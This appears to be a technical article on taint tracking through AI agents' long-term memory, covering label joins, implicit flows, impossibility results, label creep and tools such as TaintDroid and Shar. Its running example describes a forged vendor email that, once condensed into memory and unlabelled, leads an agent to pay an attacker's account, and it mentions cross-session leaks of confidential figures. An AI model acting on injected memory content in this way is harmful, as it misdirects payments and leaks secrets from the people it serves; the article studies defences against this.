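# Taint tracking through AI agents' long-term memory: why labels spread too far or get lost

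## Taint labels and how an agent's memory works

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for following data through a system. A tracker marks data that comes from an untrusted or secret source, carries the mark over to anything the system derives from that data, and checks for the mark before a sensitive action. The theory dates back to the 1970s, and for most of its history engineers applied it to ordinary programs, where every step is an instruction that a tool can inspect. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email client, a browser or a payment service.

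Many agents now also have a long-term memory. A model writes a short note about something the agent has read, and the agent uses that note days or weeks later, often after other material has been added to it. A taint label on the original text has to survive this rewriting. The label can spread to notes that contain nothing from the original text, so that the agent refuses harmless work. It can also get lost, so that the agent acts on a stranger's words as though its user had written them. Whether a tracker can avoid both failures at once depends on how labels combine and how memory systems change text.

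### Sources, sinks and the propagation rule

A *taint label* records where a piece of data came from or how far anyone may trust or share it. A *source* is a point where labelled data enters the system, such as a web page or an incoming email. A *sink* is an action, such as a payment or an outgoing message, that the system checks against the labels before running it. Between source and sink, a *propagation rule* determines a result's label from the labels of its inputs.

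Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, work through a policy for catching attacks on ordinary programs. It taints every value that the program reads from outside. The result of an arithmetic operation is tainted if either operand is tainted. And the program may not jump to a tainted address, a jump being the instruction that picks which line runs next. They apply it to a program of three lines:

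```
1  x := 2 * input
2  y := 5 + x
3  jump to y
```

With an input of 20, x becomes 40 and is tainted. On the second line, y becomes 45 and is also tainted, although the 5 came from the program's own code. The jump on the third line fails the check, so the program halts before the user's input can determine which code runs next.

The rule depends only on which inputs went into which output, not on their values. For an addition, those inputs are easy to identify because they are the operands. A language model, however, processes its whole prompt in one very large operation and returns text, with no list of operands to show which sentence of the prompt produced which sentence of the answer.

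With two labels, trusted and untrusted, the rule "tainted if either operand is tainted" covers every case. Systems with more labels need an order on them, an idea that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to Denning's 1976 work. The notation trusted ⊑ untrusted means that untrusted data is more restricted than trusted data. The *join* of several labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label in the order that is at least as restrictive as each of them. In the two-level order, joining trusted with trusted gives trusted, and every other combination gives untrusted.

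Taint labels can mark data as secret as well as untrusted. Security researchers use *integrity labels* to record how far data can be trusted and limit what it may cause, and *confidentiality labels* to record who may see it and limit where it may go. In *Cipherfix*, Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues (2022) used taint tracking to find where cryptographic programs keep secret data in memory, so that they could mask that data before the programs wrote it out.

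Mixing data moves the two kinds of label in opposite directions. Put one secret figure into a public report and the report becomes more secret than it was. Put an anonymous email into a set of checked notes and the notes become less trustworthy. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one user request to the next, writes this into its combination rule. For two values with confidentiality c and integrity i, the result has the label

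(c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂),

where ⊔ moves up the confidentiality scale and ⊓ moves down the integrity scale. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the agent planner FIDES, gets the same result by turning the integrity scale upside down. It puts trusted at the bottom and untrusted at the top, so that "up" means "more restricted" on both scales and one join serves for both. The lowest label is then (trusted, public) and the highest (untrusted, secret). If an agent summarises a trusted but secret payroll file together with a public web page that nobody has checked, the summary gets the highest label. It may neither trigger a payment nor leave the company, a restriction that neither document carried in full.

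### What a memory system does to text

When an agent opens an email with a tool, the email's text is added to the user's instructions in the context window, which is the text the model works from. Labelling is simple at this stage because the system knows which tool returned which text.

Extraction then replaces that text with new text. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory layer that developers can add to an agent. After each pair of messages, a language model receives the pair, a window of earlier messages (ten in the paper's tests) and a running summary of the whole conversation, and returns a list of short facts worth keeping. A fact drawn from an email can include an account number but omit the sender. Because the running summary goes into every extraction prompt, anything from earlier in the conversation may have shaped the wording of a new fact.

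Memory Bank, Google's equivalent, keeps only information that fits a set of topics, such as user preferences or task outcomes. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* gives the example of a user who uploads a photograph of a golden retriever with the caption "This is my dog." The system writes the memory "My dog is a golden retriever", which doesn't show that the breed came from the photograph and the ownership from the caption. Memory Bank also ignores tool calls and their results when it generates memories. An email that the agent fetched with a tool can therefore enter memory only after the user or the agent restates it in the conversation, and by then it looks like something one of them said.

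Memory systems usually reconcile a new fact with old ones when they store it. The 2025 version of Mem0 searches its database for the entries closest in meaning to the new fact (again ten in the tests) and shows them to a language model, which picks one of four operations. ADD stores the fact as a new entry, UPDATE adds information to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. In the published algorithm, UPDATE replaces the old text if the new text holds more information but keeps the entry's identifier, so an entry that began as a user's remark can become a paraphrase of somebody's email with the same identifier. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticizes such updates for discarding both the replaced value and the history of the correction.

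Mem0 has since stopped overwriting memories. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwrites sometimes erased key information, and the new version only adds entries, so an old fact and the one that supersedes it both survive. This helps taint tracking because each entry can keep its original label. However, the new version also gives facts stated by the agent the same weight as facts from the user, so an agent's restatement of an email is treated the same as the user's own words unless a label distinguishes them.

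A developer could try to keep such a label in the metadata that Memory Bank allows on each entry. But by default, when Memory Bank merges new information into an old entry and both have a value for the same field, the new value overwrites the old one. An untrusted entry that absorbs one trusted message would then be marked trusted, where a join would have kept it untrusted. Google offers a stricter setting that merges only entries with identical metadata. This avoids the mistake but leaves separate trusted and untrusted entries about the same subject.

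Some systems also revise the whole memory at once. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, gives a model a memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions, and the model writes a new store from them. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds "new insights". The original store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two, but a single sentence in the new store may draw on any mixture of the old entries and the transcripts.

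Rewriting a statement can change how certain it sounds, even when every word has a legitimate origin. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that a fully authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment that tested agents in a new session after a user had made a claim in an earlier one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after the experimenters edited the notes.

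The last steps are retrieval and action. When a new task arrives, a system like Mem0 looks up entries close to it in meaning and places them in the context window. In Anthropic's version, the agent reads and writes a directory of text documents with its ordinary file tools. Every change creates a stored version, which Anthropic attributes to the session that made it. This label is coarse, because an auditor can use it to see when the agent wrote a sentence, but not whether the sentence came from the user, a web page or an email that the agent read that day. An earlier edition of the same documentation, Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, warned that an attacker's text could get into the store this way and that later sessions would read it "as trusted memory". *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tests this weakness with a benchmark of attacks.

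A label that exists only while the agent is running cannot help when a later run reads the data from memory. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, and instead attaches the label to the memory entry. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case built on Mem0. On the first day, an agent stores a confidential forecast that a project will bring in $84.6 million. On the fourth day, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent copies the figure into it. The second session on its own contains nothing suspicious, only a memory lookup and a report.

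### A payment to Acme

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The finance team has typed notes from a signed contract with the vendor Acme into the agent's memory: Acme's bank account ends in 4417, and invoices are due after 30 days. In March, the company receives an email in Acme's name asking it to send future payments to an account ending in 9082. The email may be genuine or forged. Company policy requires someone to phone the vendor before the company pays any account whose details arrived by email.

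After the agent reads the email, its memory system condenses the email and the notes into one entry: "Acme, packaging supplier, 30-day terms. Contract account ends 4417. Acme now uses account ending 9082." The request in the email has become a plain statement. Five weeks later, a user tells the agent to pay Acme's latest invoice.

In one version of the story, the tracker applies the join. The notes were trusted but the email was not, so the whole entry is labelled untrusted. The agent decides to pay the account in the contract, takes the number ending in 4417 from the entry, and calls the payment tool. The check blocks the payment because the number is labelled untrusted, even though the company had agreed to that account in writing and the digits in the entry came from the contract. This is *overtainting*, where the tracker labels data that does not depend on the untrusted source.

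In another version, the entry has no label, either because the memory system saved it as the agent's own writing or because the label was lost when the March session ended. The agent reads that Acme "now uses" the account ending in 9082. The check finds no label, so the agent pays that account and nobody phones Acme. This is *undertainting*, in which the tracker fails to label data that depends on the source.

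A tracker is *sound* if it never undertaints, meaning that it labels all data that depends on a source. Its *precision* is the share of labelled data that actually depends on the source, and its *recall* is the share of real dependences that it finds, so a sound tracker has a recall of 100%. (Schwartz and colleagues use "precise" more strictly, for a tracker that neither overtaints nor undertaints.) A tracker that labels every memory entry is sound, but people will soon stop using it because its labels don't separate tainted entries from clean ones.

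### What counts as dependence

All of these definitions use the word "depend", and even in ordinary programs its meaning is partly a matter of choice. Schwartz and colleagues discuss the instruction that takes the exclusive-or of a number with itself, which programmers use to set a register to zero. The result is always zero, yet the simple propagation rule taints it if the number was tainted. A cryptographic hash function is harder to classify. Its output changes whenever the input does, but nobody can feasibly choose an input that produces a particular output. They argue that in some applications a tracker can treat the hash as untainted, because the attacker affects the value without controlling it.

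For agents, it helps to separate three standards of dependence. The broadest counts any influence, so the payment depends on the email if different text in its place could have led to a different payment. Under this standard, nearly everything a model writes depends on everything in its prompt, since an email could always have contained something that changed the outcome.

A narrower standard is whether content from the source carried over into the sensitive action. Cai and colleagues count content as carried over if a fragment of the source appears in the action's arguments or can be recovered from them by meaning, so a paraphrase counts as well as a copy. This is the natural standard for the leaked forecast, where the harm is that the figure appears in the report.

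The remaining standard is whether the source changed a sensitive action. Cai and colleagues compare the real run with one in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. They check whether the agent takes the action in only one of the runs, or takes it with different arguments. They use this comparison for cases where no content carried over, which correspond to what program analysts call implicit flows, but it can also be applied to every case as a standard in its own right. It compares the email with one harmless substitute, while the broadest standard covers every email anybody could have sent.

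Either of the narrower standards can be met without the other. Suppose the email had only asked for early payment, without mentioning an account, and the agent paid the contract account two weeks early. Nothing from the email appears in the payment, but the agent would not have paid that day without the email. Or suppose the email had repeated the account number in the contract. The digits in the payment match the email, but the agent would have paid the same account without it.

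| What happened | Any influence | Content carried over | Changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the contract account; the email was merely part of the same summary | yes | no | no |
| Agent pays the account given in the email | yes | yes | yes |
| Email asks for early payment; agent pays the contract account early | yes | no | yes |
| Email repeats the contract account; agent pays it on time | yes | yes | no |

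The same tracker can score very differently on these four payments, depending on the standard. A tracker that joins labels marks all four as untrusted. If any influence counts, it makes no mistakes. Under either of the narrower standards it is still sound, but two of its four alarms are false, so its precision falls to 50%. A tracker that compares the text of the email with the text of the payment marks the second and the fourth. It is perfect by the standard of content carried over. If the standard is whether an outsider changed what the company paid, one of its two alarms is false and it misses the early payment.

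## Implicit flows and the limits of exact tracking in programs

The request for early payment in the Acme example is an *implicit flow*, in which a value affects a result by determining what the program does. In an *explicit flow*, the program copies the value or computes with it. A tracker can follow explicit flows by checking the inputs of each operation as it runs. Implicit flows are harder to follow because a program can pass on information by skipping a step, and a skipped step has no inputs to check.

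Researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s, in programs of two to four lines. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, use a pair of statements in which x is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Suppose x is either 0 or 1, and y starts at 1. The program sets y to 0 if x is 0 and otherwise leaves y unchanged. Either way, y ends up equal to x, although the program never copies x. Both values that y can take are constants in the program's text, so a propagation rule based only on the operands of each assignment leaves y untainted.

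The obvious fix, labelling whatever the program assigns under a labelled condition, works only when x is 0. When x is 1, the program assigns nothing under that condition, so no label is added.

### A copy that carries no label

A slightly longer program defeats the repair for both values of x. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives a version of it and credits it to the Cambridge researcher J. S. Fenton:

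```
1  y := 0
2  z := 0
3  if x = 0 then y := 1
4  if y = 0 then z := 1
```

Suppose that x has a label, and that the tracker labels a variable whenever the program assigns it a labelled value or assigns it any value under a labelled condition.

| | Run with x = 0 | Run with x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | y = 0, clean; z = 0, clean | y = 0, clean; z = 0, clean |
| After line 3 | y = 1, labelled | y = 0, clean |
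| After line 4 | z = 0, clean | z = 1, clean |

At the end, z equals x and has no label in either run. When x is 0, the tracker correctly labels y, but the program then skips the assignment to z, so z never gets the label. When x is 1, the program leaves y at 0, which reveals that x was not 0. The tracker doesn't label y because the program didn't change it, so the condition on line 4 is treated as unlabeled too. A program could repeat these lines for every bit of a secret file and produce an exact copy with no labels.

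Denning also splits the program between two processes. One runs line 3 and ends, and the other starts later and runs line 4 on the stored value of y. The leak still occurs, even in systems whose labels can only become more restrictive. ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system, gave each process the join of the labels of all the files it had opened, but that label disappeared when the process ended, and the next process began with a fresh one. An agent with sessions days apart has the same structure. If an email leads the agent not to save a reminder to phone Acme, there is no reminder in memory to label, and a later session may pay without phoning.

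### Labelling the program's position

Fenton's remedy was to label the program's current position as well as its data. His abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, has a tag on every storage location for its label. When the program enters a conditional statement, the machine saves the current position label on a stack and replaces it with the join of that label and the condition's label. When the program leaves the statement, the machine restores the saved label. Before each assignment, it joins the labels of the inputs with the position label and checks whether a value with that label may go into the target variable. If not, it skips the assignment and continues.

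This works if every variable has a fixed label. Let x be secret, and let y and z be permanently public. If x is 0, the machine blocks line 3 from setting y to 1, because the position there is secret. So y stays 0 and line 4 sets z to 1. If x is 1, line 3 does nothing and line 4 still sets z to 1. Now make y secret instead. Line 3 can change y, but line 4 has a secret condition and can never change z, which stays 0. So whether y is public or secret, the value of z doesn't depend on x. Fenton proved that this holds in general for fixed labels, even though the machine doesn't check the assignments that a program skips.

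The machine must also skip forbidden assignments silently. Denning points out that a program could leak a secret number by deliberately committing that many violations, if the program's owner can read the record of aborted operations. An agent that tells an outsider "I can't do that because of a confidential document" has a similar problem.

Fixed labels work poorly for anything that is reused, because a variable that ever has to hold a secret must be labeled secret permanently, even while it holds a constant. A memory entry gets its label from whatever the model last wrote into it, so it behaves like a variable with a changing label. Fenton's proof fails for such variables, as the two-branch program shows.

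### What it costs to close the gap

One remedy for leaks caused by changing labels, proposed by Fenton and separately by Gat and Saal, is to undo the changes. If a variable's label rises inside a conditional statement, the machine restores the variable's old label and value when the statement ends. On line 3, y briefly becomes 1 and then returns to a clean 0, so z ends as 1 for either value of x and no longer reveals x. However, a clean variable cannot keep a value assigned inside a branch that depends on a secret, which rules out many useful programs.

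Denning preferred to keep the result and label it. Before the program runs, a compiler works out which variables each conditional statement could change. At the end of the statement, it inserts an instruction that raises those variables' labels, whether or not the assignments ran. After line 3, y has the label of x in both runs. The condition on line 4 is therefore labelled in both runs, and z gets the label too. This method is sound for the program above, but the compiler needs the program's full text, including the branches a given run skips.

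A tracker that treats every variable in both branches as dependent on the condition also overtaints. For example, a program might set a public variable to 1 if a secret h equals itself and to 0 otherwise. The variable is always 1, so it reveals nothing about h, but the tracker labels it anyway. Russo and Sabelfeld's *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* lists several published systems that work this way.

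Another option is to stop the program when it tries to assign to a clean variable inside a branch with a labelled condition. Austin and Flanagan studied this *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule in *Efficient Purely-Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009). The two-branch program stops on line 3 if x is 0, and runs to the end and sets z to 1 if x is 1. There is no need to analyse the skipped branch, because any run that would have raised a label in that branch stops there.

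The rule also stops harmless programs. If line 4 did not exist and nothing else used y, raising y's label on line 3 would do no damage, but the rule would still halt the program. A looser version allows the assignment and stops the program only if it later branches on the affected variable. Under both versions, stopping also reveals information, because anyone who sees the two-branch program halt can tell that x was 0.

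### Why watching the run is not enough

Designers of monitors with changing labels either analysed code that didn't run or blocked some safe programs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that any such monitor must do one or the other.

Their standard of security is termination-insensitive *noninterference*. Noninterference requires that changing the labelled inputs does not change what any unlabelled output shows. The termination-insensitive form ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. They accept this gap because an attacker who exploits it cannot learn a secret in time polynomial in the secret's size.

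They then show that no monitor can meet this standard and also run, without alteration, every program that a standard static analysis accepts, unless it examines instructions the program has yet to reach or branches the program skips. The static analysis, by Hunt and Sands, examines the program's whole text before it runs and lets a variable's label change from line to line.

The proof needs only the two-branch program, with an added last line that outputs z publicly, and two edited copies of it. In copy A, line 4 does nothing even if its condition holds, and in copy B, line 3 does nothing.

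```
A:  y := 0; z := 0; if x = 0 then y := 1;  if y = 0 then nothing; show z
B:  y := 0; z := 0; if x = 0 then nothing; if y = 0 then z := 1;  show z
```

Copy A always shows 0 and copy B always shows 1. Neither reveals anything about x, and the static analysis accepts both, so the monitor must let both run.

When x is 0, the original program sets y to 1 on line 3 and skips the assignment on line 4. It carries out the same steps as copy A, and the two differ only in a branch that the monitor is not allowed to inspect. Since the monitor lets copy A show 0, it must let the original show 0. When x is 1, the original skips the assignment on line 3 and carries out the same steps as copy B, so the monitor must let it show 1. The public output is then a copy of x, so the monitor is unsound.

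This result depends on the changing labels. Sabelfeld and Russo had earlier shown in *From dynamic to static and back* that, for a simple language with fixed labels, a purely dynamic monitor gives the same assurance as Denning-style static analysis. The monitor also accepts more programs, because it can ignore a dangerous line that a run never reaches.

A hybrid monitor avoids the impossibility result by also considering branches the program doesn't take. When a program branches on a secret, Russo and Sabelfeld's hybrid lists the variables that the skipped branch could have changed and raises their labels when the two branches meet again. It labels as much as static analysis does when the condition is secret, but can label less when the condition is public. Suppose a program sets a variable to a secret if a public switch is on and to 0 if it is off, then outputs the variable publicly. Static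 analysis rejects the program, but the hybrid lets it run whenever the switch is off.

The same leak affects integrity labels, which matter most for an agent that reads strangers' emails. Russo and Sabelfeld found it in a published method for tracking untrusted data. They wrote a short program in which an attacker's data determines a variable's value, but the method still labels the variable as trusted.

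The hybrid approach is a reasonable solution for ordinary programs because a tool can read the skipped branch in the source code. A language model has no such list of alternative outputs to read, so someone has to run it again to find out what it would have written if the email had been different.

### Why no procedure can be exact

Even a tracker with access to the whole program cannot always label exactly the right things. Denning and Denning show this with one line, "if f(x) halts then y := 0". Whether anything flows from x to y depends on whether the computation f(x) finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this for every computation.

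Judging each run separately, instead of the whole program in advance, does not make exact enforcement possible either. According to Denning and Denning, Jones and Lipton (1975) showed in *The Enforcement of Security Policies for Computation* that nobody can construct a mechanism that blocks all of a program's insecure runs and no others.

For any computation T, we can write a program that takes a secret whole number x, runs T for x steps, and outputs 1 if T has finished by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes because it runs T for at most x steps.

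If T never finishes, the output is 0 for every secret x. Nothing leaks, so a perfect mechanism allows every run. If T finishes after 500 steps, the output is 0 when x is below 500 and 1 otherwise, so it reveals whether x is below 500. To hide x, the mechanism must produce the same result for every x. Because the program's outputs differ, the mechanism must block every run, including the one where x is 0.

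Anyone with such a mechanism could therefore set x to 0 and see whether it blocked the run, which it would do if and only if T halts. Since T can be any computation, the mechanism would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Every tracker that works on all programs therefore makes mistakes, and its designer can only choose which kind. Denning and Denning chose overtainting. Their method rejects a program if its text contains a forbidden flow, even if that flow can never happen when the program runs. One of their examples assigns z to y inside two nested conditions, that x is 0 and that x is not 0. The assignment can never run, but the method still counts it as a flow from z to y.

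Overtainting also occurs in programs with no branches. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example s := a + b followed by t := s − b. The rule for addition correctly gives s the labels of both a and b. The rule for subtraction then passes both labels to t, although b has cancelled out and t equals a. Neutaint instead trains a neural network on a program's runs and uses the network's gradients to estimate which input bytes are influential. Across six real programs, it found these bytes with an average accuracy of 68%, a 10% improvement on the best of three rule-based tools.

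Labels also spread through shared procedures. A sorting routine must accept every kind of data, so under Denning and Denning's basic method its inputs and outputs both need the most restrictive label. A caller who sorted a public list would get back a list labeled secret. To avoid this, Denning and Denning compute the output's label for each call from that call's inputs. This is sound only if the routine keeps nothing between calls. A memory system cannot meet that condition because it exists to keep data between calls, and it needs a separate label for each item it keeps.

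### Table lookups

Programs often convert data with a table. To turn a character into its code in another alphabet, for example, a program uses the character as a position in a table and reads the entry there. Suppose a table has 256 entries and each contains its own position (0, 1, 2 and so on). Then y := table[x] gives y the same value as x, but the program reads that value from a table of constants. A tracker that labels a value by the memory cell it came from, and ignores how the program chose the cell, leaves y clean even if x is tainted.

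When a program reads y from position x of a table, Denning and Denning's rule joins the labels of the table and the position, so y gets the label of x. If the program instead writes a 1 at position x of a table of zeros, anyone who can read the table can recover x by searching for the 1. Their method therefore allows the assignment only if the whole table may hold information about x.

Following addresses in this way labels a great many values. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of tcpdump, a network tool that reads a byte from an incoming packet, uses it as a position in a table of functions, and calls the function there to print that type of packet. The programmer wrote every function in the table, so the packet can only choose among safe options. If the tracker follows addresses and forbids jumps to labelled ones, it raises an alarm on almost every run. If it ignores addresses, it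 misses attacks in which the byte points outside the table. Schwartz and colleagues do not find one policy that suits both cases.

In *Pointless Tainting?* (2009), Slowinska and Bos evaluated *pointer tainting* in practice. This technique passes the label of an address to the data read from it. Security researchers had proposed it for catching keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a user types. A keylogger detector has to follow addresses because systems translate keystrokes by looking them up in tables. Slowinska and Bos found that the labels then spread to data unrelated to the keystrokes and set off false alarms. Most of the ways they tried to contain the spread were impractical or left the detector unable to recognise attacks. They concluded that pointer tainting is unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically, though a limited form may help against some attacks that corrupt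 memory.

An agent does something similar when it looks up a memory. An email that mentions Acme may cause it to retrieve the contract notes. The notes came from the finance team, but the email determined which notes the agent read. As with the table, the retrieved text could take on the email's label or not, and the tcpdump example suggests that neither choice will be right for every sink.

### Labelling only some branches

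Possible program errors are one source of the false alarms that a tracker raises when it labels every implicit flow. Denning and Denning describe a loop that keeps adding a secret number x to a running total and writes the number of each round to a public file. The program crashes when the total becomes too large for the machine to store. A reader can then get a good estimate of x by dividing the largest number the machine can store by the last round number in the file. The possibility of a crash acts as a condition that depends on x, although the program's text contains no such condition.

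Denning and Denning rejected as impractical the idea of treating every operation that might fail as a branch, and proposed disabling all interruptions from such failures except those the programmer had explicitly handled. The problem is larger in modern languages. In Java, for example, almost any use of an object can fail if the object is missing.

King, Hicks and colleagues measured the effect in *Implicit Flows* (2008). They applied the standard algorithm for noninterference to existing authentication and cryptography code and inspected the reported leaks by hand. The algorithm found many real implicit flows that a tool limited to explicit flows would have missed. It also raised a very large number of false alarms, mostly from missing-object errors that the algorithm had to assume could happen. This is encouraging because, if most false alarms have one cause, a tool can handle that cause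 separately and programmers can review the remaining reports.

*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) is selective in a different way, adding labels only for branches that carry a lot of information. Consider a word processor that converts text by testing each character, writing one code if it is "a", another if it is "b", and so on. Each test looks like an ordinary branch, but together they reproduce the entire text, and a tracker that follows only explicit flows loses the text's labels. DTA++ analyses runs of the program to find such conversions, then creates extra propagation rules for those branches alone. In tests on eight Windows applications, including Microsoft Word, only a few branches needed the extra rules, which restored the missing labels with little overtainting.

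However, DTA++ gives up soundness. A condition that reveals only whether a number is above or below a threshold gets no label, even if that one bit is what the owner wanted to protect. The approach therefore suits policies about content, such as keeping a document from leaving the company, better than policies about decisions, because a decision whether to pay is a single bit.

### What tools in 2026 leave out

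Recent tools for ordinary software mostly do not track implicit flows. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for writing propagation rules and a tracker, Shar, that applies them to running JavaScript and Python programs. Shar detected 95.5% of 493 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and raised no alarms on 141 packages whose developers had fixed the fault. It slows programs down by a factor of 1.85, whereas an earlier browser tool that tracked implicit flows as well as explicit ones had a slowdown factor of 36.7.

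Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that tracking implicit flows improves detection of the vulnerabilities they study. This is plausible, since most of these are injection attacks, in which the attacker needs their own text to reach a sensitive operation. But two of the 22 vulnerabilities that Shar missed involved a kind of implicit flow. The attacker's text determined which object the program modified, and the program wrote a constant value to it. The argument is weaker for agents, where an attacker may gain just as much by influencing which tool the agent calls.

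Shar also removes labels at steps where information gets through. One of its rules clears the label when a program tests whether a string starts with a given prefix, because the result is only true or false. A program could rebuild the whole string without a label by running enough of these tests. But if every result kept the label, the label would spread to almost everything a program does after checking its input.

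A tool can prove its results sound and still leave out implicit flows. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) use a language model to guess which inputs of a function can reach which outputs, and a separate algorithm then tries to prove that the guess misses no flows. The algorithm succeeded for 93% of the functions covered by 97 such guesses. In one example, a function returns an error message if a web request is empty. The message is a constant, so the algorithm concludes that nothing flows from the request to the return value. This is false by the standard of noninterference, because anyone who receives the message learns that the request was empty. The proof is valid for explicit flows, the only kind it covers.

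Explicit flows are also hard to track exactly. In 16 of the 22 vulnerabilities that Shar missed, a package split a labelled value and used the pieces, which no longer had the label. In a test on n8n, a platform for automating office work, Shar also raised two false alarms about file access. Labels from user input had spread to unrelated internal strings when the software merged several objects into one.

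The vulnerability in n8n also passes through storage. An outsider submits text in a web form, and n8n saves it to a database, then later reads it back and runs it as code. Shar followed the text until n8n saved it, in one case through a chain of 278 recorded steps, but the text had no label when n8n read it back. Shar can keep labels for ordinary files by recording them under the file's name, but for a database it would have to work out from each query which stored values n8n was reading.

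## Label creep in long-running processes and stored files

When n8n saved a stranger's text to a database, Shar lost the text's label. Operating system designers have faced this problem since the late 1960s, because files outlast the programs that write them. The designers attached labels to both stored files and running programs, so that each could pass its label to the other. This reduced the number of lost labels, but labels tended to accumulate until they restricted almost everything.

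### Floating labels

An operating system can see which files and messages a running program, or *process*, reads. It can't see what the program does with them internally, so it has to assume that anything the process writes may depend on anything it has read. A *floating label*, like the one in ADEPT-50, puts this assumption into practice. The process takes on the label of everything it reads, and whatever it writes afterwards gets the process's label. If L is the process's label and ℓ is the label of the next item it reads, the rule is

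L ← L ⊔ ℓ.

Suppose the company that buys from Acme has a bookkeeping program that runs all day.

| Step | Label of the item | Label of the process afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Program starts | | trusted, public |
| Reads the company's published price list | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Reads the Acme contract | trusted, secret | trusted, secret |
| Reads a stranger's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, secret |
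| Reads the price list again | trusted, public | untrusted, secret |

By the fourth row the process has the most restrictive label possible, although nothing it read had that label. If it saves a copy of the price list, the copy gets the label "untrusted and secret", and so does any process that opens it. Reading more clean data doesn't help because a join never lowers a label.

A process that runs for long enough will pick up an untrusted label, even if untrusted inputs are rare. If each input independently has a 1% chance of being untrusted, the process has a 37% chance of still being trusted after 100 inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a less than 1% chance after 500.

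A process's label can only rise, because lowering it is unsafe even after the program has finished with the sensitive item. As Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, the program may have branched on that item, and a monitor that observes only the current run cannot determine what the skipped branch would have changed.

Security researchers were already calling this effect *label creep* when Sabelfeld and Myers wrote their survey. It affects data as well as processes, since a variable that receives a new value has to keep the more restrictive of its old and new labels. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude, citing Denning's 1982 textbook, that label creep makes run-time labelling too restrictive for general use. The US Department of Defense nevertheless prescribed this kind of labelling for secure systems in its 1985 "Orange Book".

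A server with a separate label for each user gets stuck even faster. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, describe an experimental system from 2005 in which every process has two labels. Its send label covers the data it has received so far, and its receive label sets the most restrictive data it will accept. Process P may send a message to process Q only if

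P's send label ⊑ Q's receive label,

and on delivery Q's send label becomes the join of both send labels. Suppose a web server handles a request from Ann and then one from Ben. Its send label now covers the data of both. Ann's connection may not receive Ben's data and Ben's may not receive Ann's, so the server can no longer reply to either of them.

### How much data shares one label

Designers have to decide how much stored data one label should cover, and the same choice arises in programming languages. *Types for Information Flow Control* (Rajani and Garg, 2018) places Flow Caml, which labels every value individually, at one extreme and HLIO, which tracks dependence coarsely, at the other. Fine labels are more precise, but they take up space and slow the program down.

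TaintDroid (Enck, 2014) is a modified version of Android that tracks private data, such as the phone's location, and raises an alarm when an app sends that data over the network. It mostly uses coarse labels. A single variable has its own label, but an array, a file or a message between apps has only one label for all its contents.

Label creep can occur within a single array. TaintDroid keeps one label for the whole array, so if a program stores a clean value in position 0 and the phone's location in position 1, a later read from position 0 returns the clean value with a location label. Overwriting position 1 with something harmless doesn't remove that label, because TaintDroid adds each new value's label to the array's existing one.

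TaintDroid stores each file's label alongside the file in the file system, updates the label when an app writes to the file, and applies it to whatever an app later reads from the file. The label therefore survives after the app closes, but it covers the entire file.

In practice the coarse labels did little harm, except with the IMSI, a 15-digit number that identifies a mobile subscriber. Enck tested 30 popular apps with IMSI tracking switched off and found no false alarms. The IMSI's first digits give the country and the network, and Android uses those codes as settings when it passes around many other kinds of data. The tracking system labelled the whole of each message that included them, and the label spread from there in what Enck calls an "explosion" of tainted information.

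Enck also built a version that labels individual bytes of a message. In a test that passed messages as fast as possible, labelling whole messages made Android 35% to 230% slower, and labelling bytes made it 50% to 475% slower. Finer labels would have been worth the extra slowdown for the IMSI but not for most other data. The absence of other false alarms is good evidence that coarse labels can work when the things stored together come from the same source. It is weaker evidence of accuracy in general, because nobody knew the true flows inside those apps and TaintDroid doesn't track implicit flows.

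The first version of TaintDroid labelled the whole database file that held the phone's address book. The later version labels the results of each query according to the service that supplied them, so anything from the contacts service gets an address-book label. Both methods rely on every entry in an address book being the same kind of data.

A database with mixed contents needs a label for each item. In the Asbestos web server, each table row has the label of the user it belongs to, and a trusted program stands between the database and the rest of the server. Resin, a system for web applications in PHP and Python, labels smaller pieces of data. According to Enck, it attaches policies to individual bytes, saves them with the data in files and SQL databases, and restores them when the application reads the data back. A sentence that mixes a user's words with a stranger's can then keep two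 labels, if the program copied the words unchanged.

Trackers without such support lose labels when data is saved, because they attach labels to live objects and running operations. Zhang and colleagues use a table of file names to keep Shar's labels for ordinary files, but even this works only if the program reads a file under the path it was saved to. A program that Shar isn't monitoring could break the link by renaming the file.

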